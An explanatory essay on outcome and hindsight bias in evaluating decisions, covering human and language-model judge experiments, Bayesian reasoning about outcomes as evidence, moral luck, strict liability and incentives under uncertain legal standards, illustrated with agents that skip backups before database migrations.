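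A student might have suspected that the doctor knew something the description left out. The third experiment removed that possibility by using a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won, so they rated him lower even for missing a win he couldn't have foreseen.

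In the fifth experiment, the decision-maker with better luck made the worse choice. Students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, with each red card winning them $20 apiece. In one version, the classmate drew first from a mystery deck, with an unknown share of red cards, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Because a red card is a reason to stay with the mystery deck and a black card is a reason to leave it, switching was wrong after a win and right after a loss. Yet of the 29 students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

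The other two experiments looked at possible explanations for the bias. In the second, good outcomes drew attention to the arguments in favour of a decision only when physicians made it, not when patients did, so this effect can't explain the whole bias. In the fourth, students predicted how competent a doctor would be in future, knowing that other staff carried out the operations. Even students who thought the outcome irrelevant gave slightly higher predictions (3.4 points on a 100-point scale) to doctors whose decisions had turned out well.

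Believing that outcomes shouldn't count does little to stop them from affecting people's judgments. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether outcomes should matter, and seven said no. All seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight wrongly thought they had ignored the outcomes.

The first experiment had only twenty students, but its result has been replicated in a larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 people after publishing their analysis plan (preregistration). They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. They found a d between 0.77 and 1.1, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. At a d of 1, the average rating after a success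 is higher than about 84% of the ratings after a failure. The effect was probably larger this time because each person saw only one outcome and had no earlier answer to repeat. Most real reviewers are in the same position. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, d was still 0.64, though with a wide margin of uncertainty.

### Judging a flood before and after it happens

Neither bias necessarily changes a verdict, because a reviewer can think a little less of a decision and still find it reasonable. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight changes findings of negligence in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*.

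Seventy-six Stanford students each watched a half-hour slide show with recorded testimony. The city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually froze from December to April. In the foresight version, a planning committee had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch the bridge all winter in case ice or debris blocked the river. In the hindsight version, the city had decided not to pay for an operator. During the bridge's first winter, a loose barge jammed under it, the river flooded a bakery, and the bakery sued.

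The same actors read almost the same testimony in both versions. A meteorologist said that in 60 years the river had never risen as high as the new bridge. A dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter during his ten years on the job. A retired inspector claimed that four or five had done so in his 40 years, but couldn't recall when.

The instructions reduced Learned Hand's formula to whether the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. Only then was the precaution worth taking, because the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million. The judge told jurors to estimate the probability from what the city knew when it made its decision.

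In foresight, 6 of 25 participants acting as planners (24%) would have hired the operator. In hindsight, 29 of 51 acting as jurors (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one.

The change in the estimates was modest. The averages Kamin and Rachlinski report for each side imply an overall estimate of about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. This four-point difference was enough to reverse the majority because the threshold lay between the two estimates. Answers of 5% and 15% were especially popular, so some students may also have first decided who should win and then chosen a number to match.

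About half the jurors in the hindsight version received a warning. The judge reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The defence lawyer asked them to picture an operator sitting in a booth all winter for nothing. Of the warned jurors, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who received no warning.

This experiment was too small to prove that warnings fail, though it is often cited as proof. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the warning runs from 29 percentage points fewer findings of liability to 25 points more. Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that the jurors never did the exercise. In earlier studies where thinking about other outcomes had helped, participants had to write down reasons those outcomes might have occurred.

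The gap between foresight and hindsight is more secure, but its exact size is uncertain. The participants were students who judged alone rather than as a jury. The trial version left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have raised the number of findings against the city. Unlike a planning meeting, a trial also prompts people to assign blame. No group judged the city after a winter without a flood, so the 33-point gap is not strictly a difference between judgments made after different outcomes.

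The experiment also does not establish which group estimated the risk correctly. People may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, in which case the planners were too relaxed. But jurors are legally required to judge the city by what seemed reasonable beforehand, and they depart from that standard whichever group was wrong. Judging the city more harshly in hindsight also encourages over-compliance. If the true risk is 9% and the city expects jurors to put it at 13%, it will spend $100,000 to avert an expected loss of $90,000.

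### How the outcome reaches the verdict

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, studied how outcomes come to affect blame in ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. In the main scenario, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She has paid for flood protection in the past, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

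Participants who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely and that the farmer had weaker grounds for expecting no flood. They also considered her more negligent and more blameworthy. The effects on these four ratings ranged from d = 0.61 to d = 0.78. The effect on how much punishment they thought she deserved was larger, at d = 1.18.

Kneer and Skoczeń then estimated that very little of the effect on blame remains after controlling for people's ratings of probability and negligence. The data fit a chain in which the deaths make the flood seem foreseeable, which makes the farmer seem negligent and therefore blameworthy. The same steps explained only about a third of the effect on punishment. This kind of analysis relies on correlations between answers that each person gave within a few minutes, so it can't establish the order of the steps on its own.

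A further experiment tested the chain by intervening on its first link: both groups read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%. The effect on negligence fell from 0.61 to 0.28 and was no longer statistically detectable. The effect on blame fell from 0.70 to 0.38, which suggests that some outcome bias remains even when the probability is fixed, as in the roulette experiment. More than half of the participants still gave a probability above 5%, so the expert's figure might reduce both effects further if it were harder to overlook.

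Kneer and Skoczeń showed people both farmers side by side, so that only the outcome differed. About 80% gave the two the same probabilities, allowing for small slips on the sliding scale, and about as many rated them equally negligent. This suggests that the effect of outcomes on judgments of negligence is a bias, and that "negligent" in ordinary speech doesn't partly mean that harm resulted. A smaller majority blamed the farmers equally, and only about half thought they deserved the same punishment. So on reflection, most people don't think outcomes bear on negligence, but many think they bear on punishment. An operator who restricts an agent more severely after a large loss than after a near miss isn't necessarily confused, as long as they would have found the agent equally careless in both cases.

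### Doctors and judges

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, but *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024) found both biases in physicians who judged written accounts of emergency cases. The response rate was low, and only one participant had experience with disciplinary committees, so it remains unclear whether such experience helps.

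Judges have had mixed success at setting aside a known outcome. In *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001), Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 167 American federal magistrate judges an account of a lawsuit and one of three versions of how the appeal had ended. The judges had to say which result had been most likely beforehand. For each result, the judges who had read that it occurred chose it far more often than the others did.

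The same researchers later found an exception in rulings on probable cause, the level of suspicion that police in the United States generally need before they search. In their experiments, judges who knew that a search had turned up evidence ruled much like judges who had to decide before any search took place. Lay people seem to find it harder to set the outcome aside. Kamin and Rachlinski describe an earlier study in which students and people called for jury service had more sympathy for someone suing the police when officers had found nothing. Judges may do better because detailed precedents on searches direct their attention to what the police knew. If so, one wouldn't expect them to resist hindsight as well under an open-ended standard such as reasonable care.

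### Language models

Early studies found hindsight bias in models too. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2024) repeated experiments from moral and legal psychology on GPT-4 and other models of that time, and found that the models showed larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility. This may be partly because the models' answers varied less than people's. Measures such as Cohen's d divide the difference in averages by that variation, so the same difference gives a larger effect size when answers vary less.

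*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases in management scenarios. Its bias score runs from −1 to 1 and is usually the difference between two answers divided by the larger one, so answers of 60% and 40% score 0.33. For hindsight bias, all 20 models scored between 0.12 and 0.53, with an average of 0.33. A program that answered at random scored 0.01.

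These models are now several generations old, and findings from 2026 are mixed. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied how exposure to later data affects models' judgments of clinical timelines. They found shifts consistent with hindsight bias, according to Jhang's summary in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026). *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines how hindsight can also enter through the construction of the test cases.

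Jhang's own experiment had a different result. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Suppose that the situation is a man leaving his bicycle unlocked outside a station, and the outcome is that someone steals it. The model answered under four conditions, each time in a fresh conversation:

- In foresight, it read only about the unlocked bicycle and estimated the probability of a theft.
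- In hindsight with an instruction to ignore, it read about the theft and had to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.
- In hindsight without that instruction, it read about the theft and answered the same question about what it would have predicted.
- For confirmation, it read about the theft and then received the original foresight question, to which the right answer was now 100%.

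In all four model configurations where Jhang formally tested the difference, estimates were slightly lower in the second condition than in the first, whereas hindsight bias would make them higher.

| Model | Change from foresight, with the instruction to ignore | Further change without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Down by at least 1.2 points | None confirmed |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Down by at least 1.8 points | Up by 3.9 points |
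| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | Down by at least 0.3 points | None confirmed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | Down by at least 2.4 points | Up by 0.9 points |

The instruction therefore affected at least two of the configurations, and the models may have overcorrected. Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The situations come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, and the wording of the retrospective question may also have lowered the estimates.

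Two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, were not formally tested in this way. Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of one, to make them consider more possibilities, but the effects of this remedy were unpredictable. In the confirmation condition, it increased gpt-oss-120b's error by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. In the condition that told models to ignore the outcome, it moved Gemini 3.8 Flash on its high setting 4.5 points towards the known outcome.

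These studies may disagree because their material differs. A one-sentence situation contains few details that could look significant once the outcome is known, whereas a patient's history or an agent's log contains hundreds. Newer models may also be better than those of 2024 at following an instruction to ignore something. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Jhang also asked for probabilities rather than verdicts, and Duluth's jurors showed how much a verdict can change when an estimate moves by a few points. It would be unwise to assume that a current language-model judge is free of hindsight bias when it reads a long record and decides whether an agent took reasonable care. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies agents that write lessons for themselves after lucky or unlucky runs, and the same caution applies to them.

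### Ignoring the outcome or withholding it

A judge who tries to ignore an outcome has to work out what he or she would have thought without knowing it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests whether models can do this with information about race, gender and the user's identity. It doesn't test outcomes, so its results bear on hindsight only by analogy. But a researcher can give the same model the same case with and without one piece of information and measure exactly how much difference it makes, which is impossible with people.

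Christian and Mazor gave 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some versions mentioned the applicant's race and gender and others didn't. Christian and Mazor measured each model's preference for "yes" in logits, the logarithm of the odds. One more logit raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. The table gives the average distance, in either direction, between a model's answer and its answer when race and gender weren't mentioned.

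| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| A request to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every one of these interventions moved the model's answers further from what it would have said if it really hadn't known the information. Some of them still improved another measure by reducing the average advantage of one group over another. The two measures differ because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, GPT-4.1 favoured men in one scholarship case, and when asked to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a wider margin.

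Jhang's results are averages of the same kind, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model overestimates one probability by 10 points and underestimates another by 12, its average shift is only −1 point, but both answers are badly wrong. A small average shift therefore doesn't show that an instruction to ignore the outcome gives the right verdict in a particular case.

Christian and Mazor got much better results by withholding information. They showed each model the answer that a fresh copy of itself had given to a redacted version of the case, and the models mostly adopted it. The models' decisions came closer to the blind ones than under any of the instructions, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

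The models were worse at blinding themselves. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for consulting a fresh copy of itself and told it to ignore race and gender, it used the tool in only 24% of cases, and a third of the questions it sent still contained gendered pronouns. In a separate set of disputes between the user and someone else, it accepted the blind copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. A developer who wants a blind verdict on an agent's conduct should therefore remove the outcome from the record before any judge sees it, and use the verdict without revising it.

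Earlier grades need the same treatment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studied how scores from a previous evaluation influence a language-model judge. Neither an explicit warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect, though the test covered only one model and one task.

Hiding the outcome from a judge takes more than deleting the last line of a log. Earlier entries, such as attempts to restore a database, can also reveal that something went wrong, so the record should stop at the moment of decision. If an operator sends only failures for review, the judge can infer the outcome from receiving the file. Mixing in files from migrations that went well prevents this.

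A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models asked to answer as of an earlier date often use information that became available only later. If a model was trained on the case of the barge *Anna C*, no redaction would hide the outcome from it. This is less of a problem for an agent's new logs, which no model has been trained on.

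For human judges, the closest equivalent is a split trial, in which the jury decides on negligence before it hears other parts of the case. Kamin and Rachlinski cite two studies suggesting that juries find defendants liable less often when courts try liability separately from damages. These studies are only indirect evidence about hindsight, because the juries still knew that an accident had happened. As of 1995, no court had split a trial to hide the accident itself, and it is hard to see how one could, since a lawsuit normally implies that somebody was harmed.

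Outside reviewers have no personal stake in the verdict, but hindsight can still bias them. The doctors who judged emergency cases and the magistrates who judged appeals were all outsiders, and knowing the outcome still affected them. The case for an outside reviewer is therefore strongest when the reviewer doesn't know the outcome. Waiting doesn't remove the effect of knowing it either. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), participants judged the same events both in foresight and in hindsight. Two weeks later, when told to answer as in foresight, those who had last judged in hindsight gave the true outcomes an average probability of 63%, compared with 54% for the others.

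Some remedies can partly help when the outcome can't be hidden. Kneer and Skoczeń asked one group to estimate the probability of a flood before learning what had happened, which only slightly reduced the outcome's effect on their later judgments. Another group read both possible endings and then learned which had occurred. This roughly halved the effect on blame, from 0.94 to 0.48, and the effects on probability and negligence were no longer detectable. The warning to Duluth's jurors failed, but this method may have worked because participants read the alternative ending and didn't have to imagine it.

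The expert's figure of 5% stabilised probability estimates the most. But a real expert witness calculates such a figure after the accident, so hindsight may affect it too. An agent can avoid this by recording its estimate of the chance of a loss, and the basis for it, before it acts. A provider's statistics from earlier migrations would be better still, because an agent making its own estimate could write down a conveniently low number.

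Withholding the outcome also has a cost, because a bad result is sometimes real evidence that the decision was careless.

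## When is the outcome good evidence about the decision?

Suppose a nurse leaves the railing of a patient's bed down, and the patient falls out. Someone who knows nothing else about the case may reasonably think worse of the nurse than if the patient had slept soundly. The fall suggests that the patient was restless, and the nurse was in a position to see that. Baron and Hershey, whose experiments demonstrated outcome bias, discuss a case like this and accept that judging a decision by its outcome isn't always a mistake. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

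1. Information that becomes available only after a decision has no bearing on how good the decision was.
2. A judge often doesn't know everything that the decision-maker knew.
3. Bad outcomes are more common when the decision-maker had reason to expect them, so a bad outcome is evidence about what the decision-maker knew.
4. A judge who already knows everything the decision-maker knew can learn nothing more about it from the outcome. If the outcome still changes the judgment, that is bias.

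Outcomes are most useful when there is little else to go on, especially if decision-makers have a motive to hide what they knew.

So researchers can't demonstrate a bias merely by showing that people think better of decisions that turned out well. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of the fallacy of affirming the consequent, and argued that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

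If careless agents lose data more often than careful ones, an agent that loses data is more likely to have been careless than it seemed before the loss. Bayes' rule gives the size of the increase. It doesn't follow that the agent was probably careless. That inference is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained.

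### What a lost database is evidence of

Suppose 10% of agents skip the backup before a migration, and a reviewer learns only that one agent lost the data. As before, the chance of a loss is 3% without a backup and 1% with one. Bayes' rule starts from the odds that the agent skipped the backup, which are 1 to 9. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a loss without a backup divided by the probability of a loss with one:

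(1/9) × (3% / 1%) = 1/3.

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%, and counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 migrations, the 100 agents that skip the backup lose data 3 times on average, and the 900 that make one lose data 9 times. So 3 of the 12 losses follow a skipped backup. A loss raises the probability that the agent skipped the backup from 10% to 25%, but the agent probably made a backup.

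A safe migration is much weaker evidence. It lowers the probability of a skipped backup from 10% to about 9.8%, because data usually survives with or without a backup. A long record is more informative. If each agent either always makes backups or never does, 100 safe migrations in a row lower the probability that the agent skips backups to 1.4%.

The starting odds matter too. The American judge Richard Posner has argued that an unbiased court should begin from even odds. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, replies that a court seeking the truth should start from how common wrongdoing actually is. A reviewer who started from even odds and then counted the loss as evidence would put the chance of a skipped backup at 75%, three times the correct figure.

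Once the log records whether the agent made a backup, the outcome adds no evidence on that question. But the log may not record whether the agent checked that the backup could be restored, and a loss of data is still evidence about that.

Some outcomes are much stronger evidence than others. Wittlin compares a surgical team that leaves a sponge inside a patient with one whose patient dies of a heart attack after the operation. The death may be the worse outcome, but heart attacks also happen after careful surgery, and careful teams almost never leave sponges behind. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident like the sponge alone. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose 10% of agents don't count the records after copying them in a migration. These agents lose half the records without noticing in one in 100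 migrations, compared with one in 100,000 for other agents. If an agent loses half the records this way, the probability that it skipped the count is about 99%.

The size of a loss can be informative for the same reason. When a client wants a safe investment, a careful adviser could easily lose 2% of the money but is much less likely to lose 40%. A loss of 99% may point to fraud.

Courts disagree about when to admit facts discovered only after the decision. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), an American police officer had shot and killed a driver. The officer said the man had moved quickly, as if reaching for a weapon. Other witnesses disputed this, and a search found no weapon. The appeals court's majority held that the lack of a weapon was irrelevant because the officer couldn't have known about it when he fired. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide what movement the driver had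 made and whether to believe the officer. The dissenters were right on Bayesian grounds, because an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a gun. A jury can use the fact this way and still judge the officer only on what he saw.

But no outcome can show how much care is enough. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at a casino's roulette table. The chance of losing is 52.6%, so whether he wins has no bearing on whether the bet was prudent. Likewise, a reviewer can't tell from the loss of a database whether an expected saving of one hour was enough to make the backup obligatory.

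### When the risk was higher than anyone thought

An outcome can also reveal something that nobody knew. Suppose everyone puts the chance of losing data in a migration without a backup at about 3%. That estimate includes a 1% chance that the storage software has a hidden fault, which would raise the risk from 2.5% to 50%. After one loss, the probability of a fault rises from 1% to 17%, and the estimated risk for the next unprotected migration on the same software rises to about 10%. The next agent therefore has much more reason to make a backup than the first one had.

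Now suppose engineers investigate and find the fault. The risk was 50%, but the agent may have had no way of knowing that. Wittlin points out that an outcome counts against a risk estimate only if both the outcome is evidence that the estimate was wrong and the error is evidence that it was unreasonable. If the software's release notes warned of the fault, an agent that read them would have estimated a much higher risk, so an estimate of 3% suggests that it didn't read them. If nobody had discovered the fault yet, careful and careless agents would all have estimated 3%, so the error isn't evidence of carelessness.

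A reviewer often can't tell whether a more careful agent would have done better. Wittlin discusses a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain before a day that turns out dry. The dry day doesn't count against the forecaster if no meteorologist could have understood the weather, but it may count a little if the reviewer doesn't know why the day stayed dry.

Baron and Hershey's argument assumes that a judge who has all of the decision-maker's evidence can also tell how strongly it pointed to each outcome. Hedden (2019) questions this in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*. Suppose you have complete data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember one step of the statistical formula. One version of the formula gives a 99.9% chance that an exposed person will get the cancer, and the other gives 0.1%. If you then learn that the person did get it, you should be much more confident in the version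 that gave 99.9%. The outcome has helped you interpret data you already had.

Bronfman's *Rationality in Hindsight* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing ideal reasoning to an expert. Learning that an expert lawyer considers a ruling lawful should make you more confident that it is. By the same logic, learning that it is lawful should make you more confident that the expert thought so. Bronfman argues that we should defer to ideal reasoning about the evidence at least as much as to an expert, so an outcome is some evidence of what it was reasonable to expect.

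Bronfman acknowledges that this can seem unfair, because it criticises people based on facts they couldn't have known. One answer is that the reviewer uses the outcome only to check their own reading of the record, which the agent could also have read correctly. But the outcome is most informative when the record is hard to interpret, which is also when a misreading is easiest to excuse. Suppose a reviewer studies an ambiguous disk warning for a week and still thinks a 3% risk and a 30% risk are equally likely readings. A loss should then make the reviewer 91% confident that the right figure was 30%, but an agent that read a warning that hard to interpret as 3% made an understandable mistake.

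Hedden's argument also applies to the mock jurors who judged Duluth's drawbridge. Someone who thinks a flood risk of 5% and one of 15% are equally likely would estimate 10% beforehand and should estimate 12.5% after a flood. The four-point shift in that experiment therefore isn't necessarily irrational. But Hedden accepts that people can adjust too far, and his argument can't justify rating gamblers by their luck, as students did even when everyone knew the exact odds. Most people who compared Kneer and Skoczeń's two strawberry farmers side by side also didn't treat the flood as evidence of a higher risk.

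A reviewer who learns of a loss can search the record again for facts that others missed. If the reviewer finds one that the agent could have known, a different reviewer who doesn't know the outcome can judge the record with that fact included.

### Moral luck

Some philosophers think outcomes affect blame directly, even when a judge has nothing left to learn from them. For example, two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver has a child in his path. Many people would blame that driver more.

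This is a case of moral luck, which Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made a central topic in ethics in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that such judgments conflict with the Control Principle, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. Neither driver controlled where the child was, so if the principle is true, they are equally to blame.

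Nagel saw that the principle undermines much more than judgments about results, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis might have led an exemplary life if an employer had moved him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel argued that if we set aside everything that depends on luck, almost nothing is left to judge. Williams drew attention to the special kind of regret that a lorry driver feels after running over a child through no fault of his own, which may include a wish to make amends. We would not expect a bystander to feel this regret.

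One reply is that we rarely know exactly how careless a driver was, so we treat the harm as evidence of carelessness and blame the unlucky driver more. If we knew that the two drivers had been equally careless, we would blame them equally. This is essentially Baron and Hershey's argument again. Kneer and Skoczeń's study supports it, since it found that outcomes affect blame mostly through judgments of probability and negligence.

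Michael Zimmerman distinguishes what people are responsible for from how blameworthy they are. The unlucky driver is responsible for a death and the other driver isn't, but they are equally blameworthy. David Enoch compares moral judgment with judging a basketball coach who must choose a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can assess her choice without knowing whether the shot went in, and the quality of the choice predicts her future decisions better than the result does. An operator deciding whether to use an agent again has the same reason to look at how the agent made its decision.

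Others accept moral luck. Michael Moore points out that we feel more guilt when we cause harm and more resentment towards those who succeed in causing it. He thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* also argues that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. The opponents' explanations of these feelings seem at least as good, and defenders of moral luck still have to explain how a result beyond someone's control changes what that person deserves.

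We can judge whether someone took reasonable care without settling this dispute. Even someone who blames the unlucky driver more can agree that both drivers took equally little care. Likewise, two agents that skip the same backup take equally little care, even if only one of them loses the data.

### Strict liability

Susan Wolf argues that it is a virtue to take responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires. The law sometimes requires something similar through strict liability, under which people must pay for harm even if they weren't careless. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. Water burst through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage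 if it escaped.

Strict liability can encourage people to take care without a court having to decide whether they did. Suppose the company that provides the migrating agent must pay for every lost database. Making a backup then costs the company less on average than skipping it, so the company has a reason to make one. No court has to estimate how large the risk looked beforehand, so hindsight bias is less likely to affect the result. The company also pays for the one loss in 100 that happens despite a backup, which discourages needless migrations. If it were liable only for carelessness, it could ignore those losses.

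But under strict liability, customers who expect compensation have less reason to keep their own copies. Somebody still has to establish what caused the loss and how much the data was worth, and the threat of liability has little effect on a provider that couldn't pay. Strict liability suits compensation better than punishment, because a duty to pay doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Kneer and Skoczeń note Western criminal law's "deep distaste" for it.

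## How should an agent act when it cannot know where the line will be drawn?

Under a standard such as reasonable care, an agent has to decide how much risk to take before anyone decides how much was acceptable. A provider that must pay for every lost database doesn't need to predict that judgment.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out how a rational actor responds to this uncertainty. It can lead the actor to take more care than is best for everyone affected (over-compliance) or less (under-compliance), even when judges get the standard right on average.

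### A limit that nobody knows in advance

Let x be the amount of risk an actor takes, such as how many checks a migrating agent skips. Taking more risk gives the actor a benefit B(x), such as saved time, and causes other people an expected harm L(x). Each extra unit of risk adds less benefit than the one before, and more harm. The best level for everyone, x*, is where B(x) − L(x) is largest. At that level, a little more risk adds exactly as much harm as benefit:

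B′(x*) = L′(x*).

The prime marks the rate at which a quantity grows as x rises.

After the actor has chosen x, a judge sets a limit z. The actor pays for all the expected harm, L(x), if x exceeds z, and pays nothing otherwise. If everybody knew that z would equal x*, the actor would choose x*, because taking less risk would give up some benefit for nothing and taking more would make the actor pay for all the harm.

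Now suppose the actor knows only how likely each limit is. Let F(x) be the probability that the limit falls below x, which is also the probability that the judge condemns an actor who chose x. The actor then expects to gain

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

As x rises, this grows at the rate B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x). Calfee and Craswell evaluate the rate at x* to see which way the actor will drift. Because B′ equals L′ there, it becomes

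[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

If the result is positive, the actor gains by taking too much risk, so it under-complies. If the result is negative, the actor gains by taking too little, so it over-complies.

The term [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) is the extra harm that the actor can expect not to pay for. In *Legal Error*, Schwartz (1998) describes a driver who could slow down at a cost of $4 to herself and spare others $6 of expected harm. She ought to slow down, but if courts would hold her liable only half the time, slowing down saves her only $3 in expected damages, so she keeps her speed.

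The term F′(x*)L(x*) has the opposite effect. A little more care reduces the chance of a bad verdict, and therefore of paying full damages. A driver who slows from 31 to 30 miles per hour may escape liability for an entire accident, not just for the harm the extra mile per hour would have caused.

### How much uncertainty tips the balance

Suppose B(x) = 4x − x² and L(x) = x². Then B(x) − L(x) is 4x − 2x², which is largest at x* = 1. Let the limit be equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 − w and 1 + w, so that judges are right on average and w measures how widely they vary. An actor who chooses 1 has an even chance of condemnation, so F(1) = 1/2, and F′(1) = 1/(2w). Since L′(1) = 2 and L(1) = 1, the expression becomes

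(1/2) × 2 − 1/(2w) × 1 = 1 − 1/(2w).

This is negative when w is below 0.5 and positive when w is above 0.5. When w is exactly 0.5, the two effects cancel, and the actor chooses the best level despite the uncertainty.

Setting the derivative of P(x) to zero gives the actor's actual choice, which solves 3x² + (6w − 2)x − 8w = 0. At w = 0.25, the answer is about 0.90. Compared with choosing 1, the actor gives up 0.20 of benefit, but its chance of condemnation falls from 50% to 31% and its expected payment falls by 0.25. At w = 0.8, the answer is about 1.07, because judges vary so much that a little more care hardly changes the chance of condemnation.

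| Spread of limits (w) | Risk chosen when paying for all the harm | Chance of a favourable verdict at that level | Risk chosen when paying only for excess harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 100% | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 69% | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 46% | 1.22 |

Over-compliance is greatest when the uncertainty is fairly small. At w = 0.15, the actor stays below every limit a judge might set because it gives up little by doing so. A vaguer standard therefore doesn't always make people more cautious. Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment. Participants took more care than was best when the limit varied only a little, but less than was best once it varied enough. Even slight variation also made individual participants' choices erratic, which a theory of rational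 actors doesn't predict.

### Paying only for the excess

People are drawn to over-comply when narrowly missing the standard makes them liable for all the resulting harm. Schwartz describes an alternative rule, proposed by the legal scholars Kahan and Grady, under which people pay only for harm that the required care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a fence protects passers-by from cricket balls, and the best height is ten feet, but every judge mistakenly demands eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence would pay only for balls that fly between ten and eleven feet high, because a higher ball would have cleared the required fence too. The extra foot would cost more than the harm it prevents, so the owner still builds to ten feet.

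In Calfee and Craswell's notation, an actor whose x exceeds z now pays L(x) − L(z). The rate at x* becomes

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*),

which is never negative. Someone slightly over the limit pays almost nothing, so there is no large bill to avoid by taking extra care. The chance of escaping payment remains, and the actor under-complies whenever that chance is above zero. The last column of the table shows this for the same example.

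Schwartz suggests that courts may charge only for the excess harm when they can separate it easily, as with the fence, and for all the harm when they can't. The excess is hard to separate when a database is lost. The chance of a loss is 3% without a backup and 1% with one, so a third of the losses after a skipped backup would have happened anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. A court could charge two-thirds of every loss, though courts often ignore the problem and charge the full amount.

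### What the result assumes

Calfee and Craswell assume that the actor is risk-neutral, meaning it minds a sure loss of one hour as much as a 1% chance of losing 100 hours. They show that a risk-averse actor, who minds the gamble more, has a stronger incentive to over-comply. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating advanced AI, observes that broad principles can lead to over-compliance or under-compliance, depending on the regulated company's attitude to risk.

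Risk neutrality may suit AI agents better than people in one respect, since reinforcement learning adjusts a model to raise its expected reward. But the reward may not reflect the size of the harm. In the earlier example of training in groups, rescaling can make a loss of 100 hours count for less than three times as much as an hour saved.

The calculation also assumes that every actor has the same benefits and causes the same harm, that actors know how likely each limit is, and that judges are right on average. If hindsight made judges stricter, so that limits centred on 0.9 instead of 1, the actor in the example with w = 0.25 would reduce its risk from 0.90 to 0.87. If careless conduct often escaped review, actors would have a stronger incentive to under-comply.

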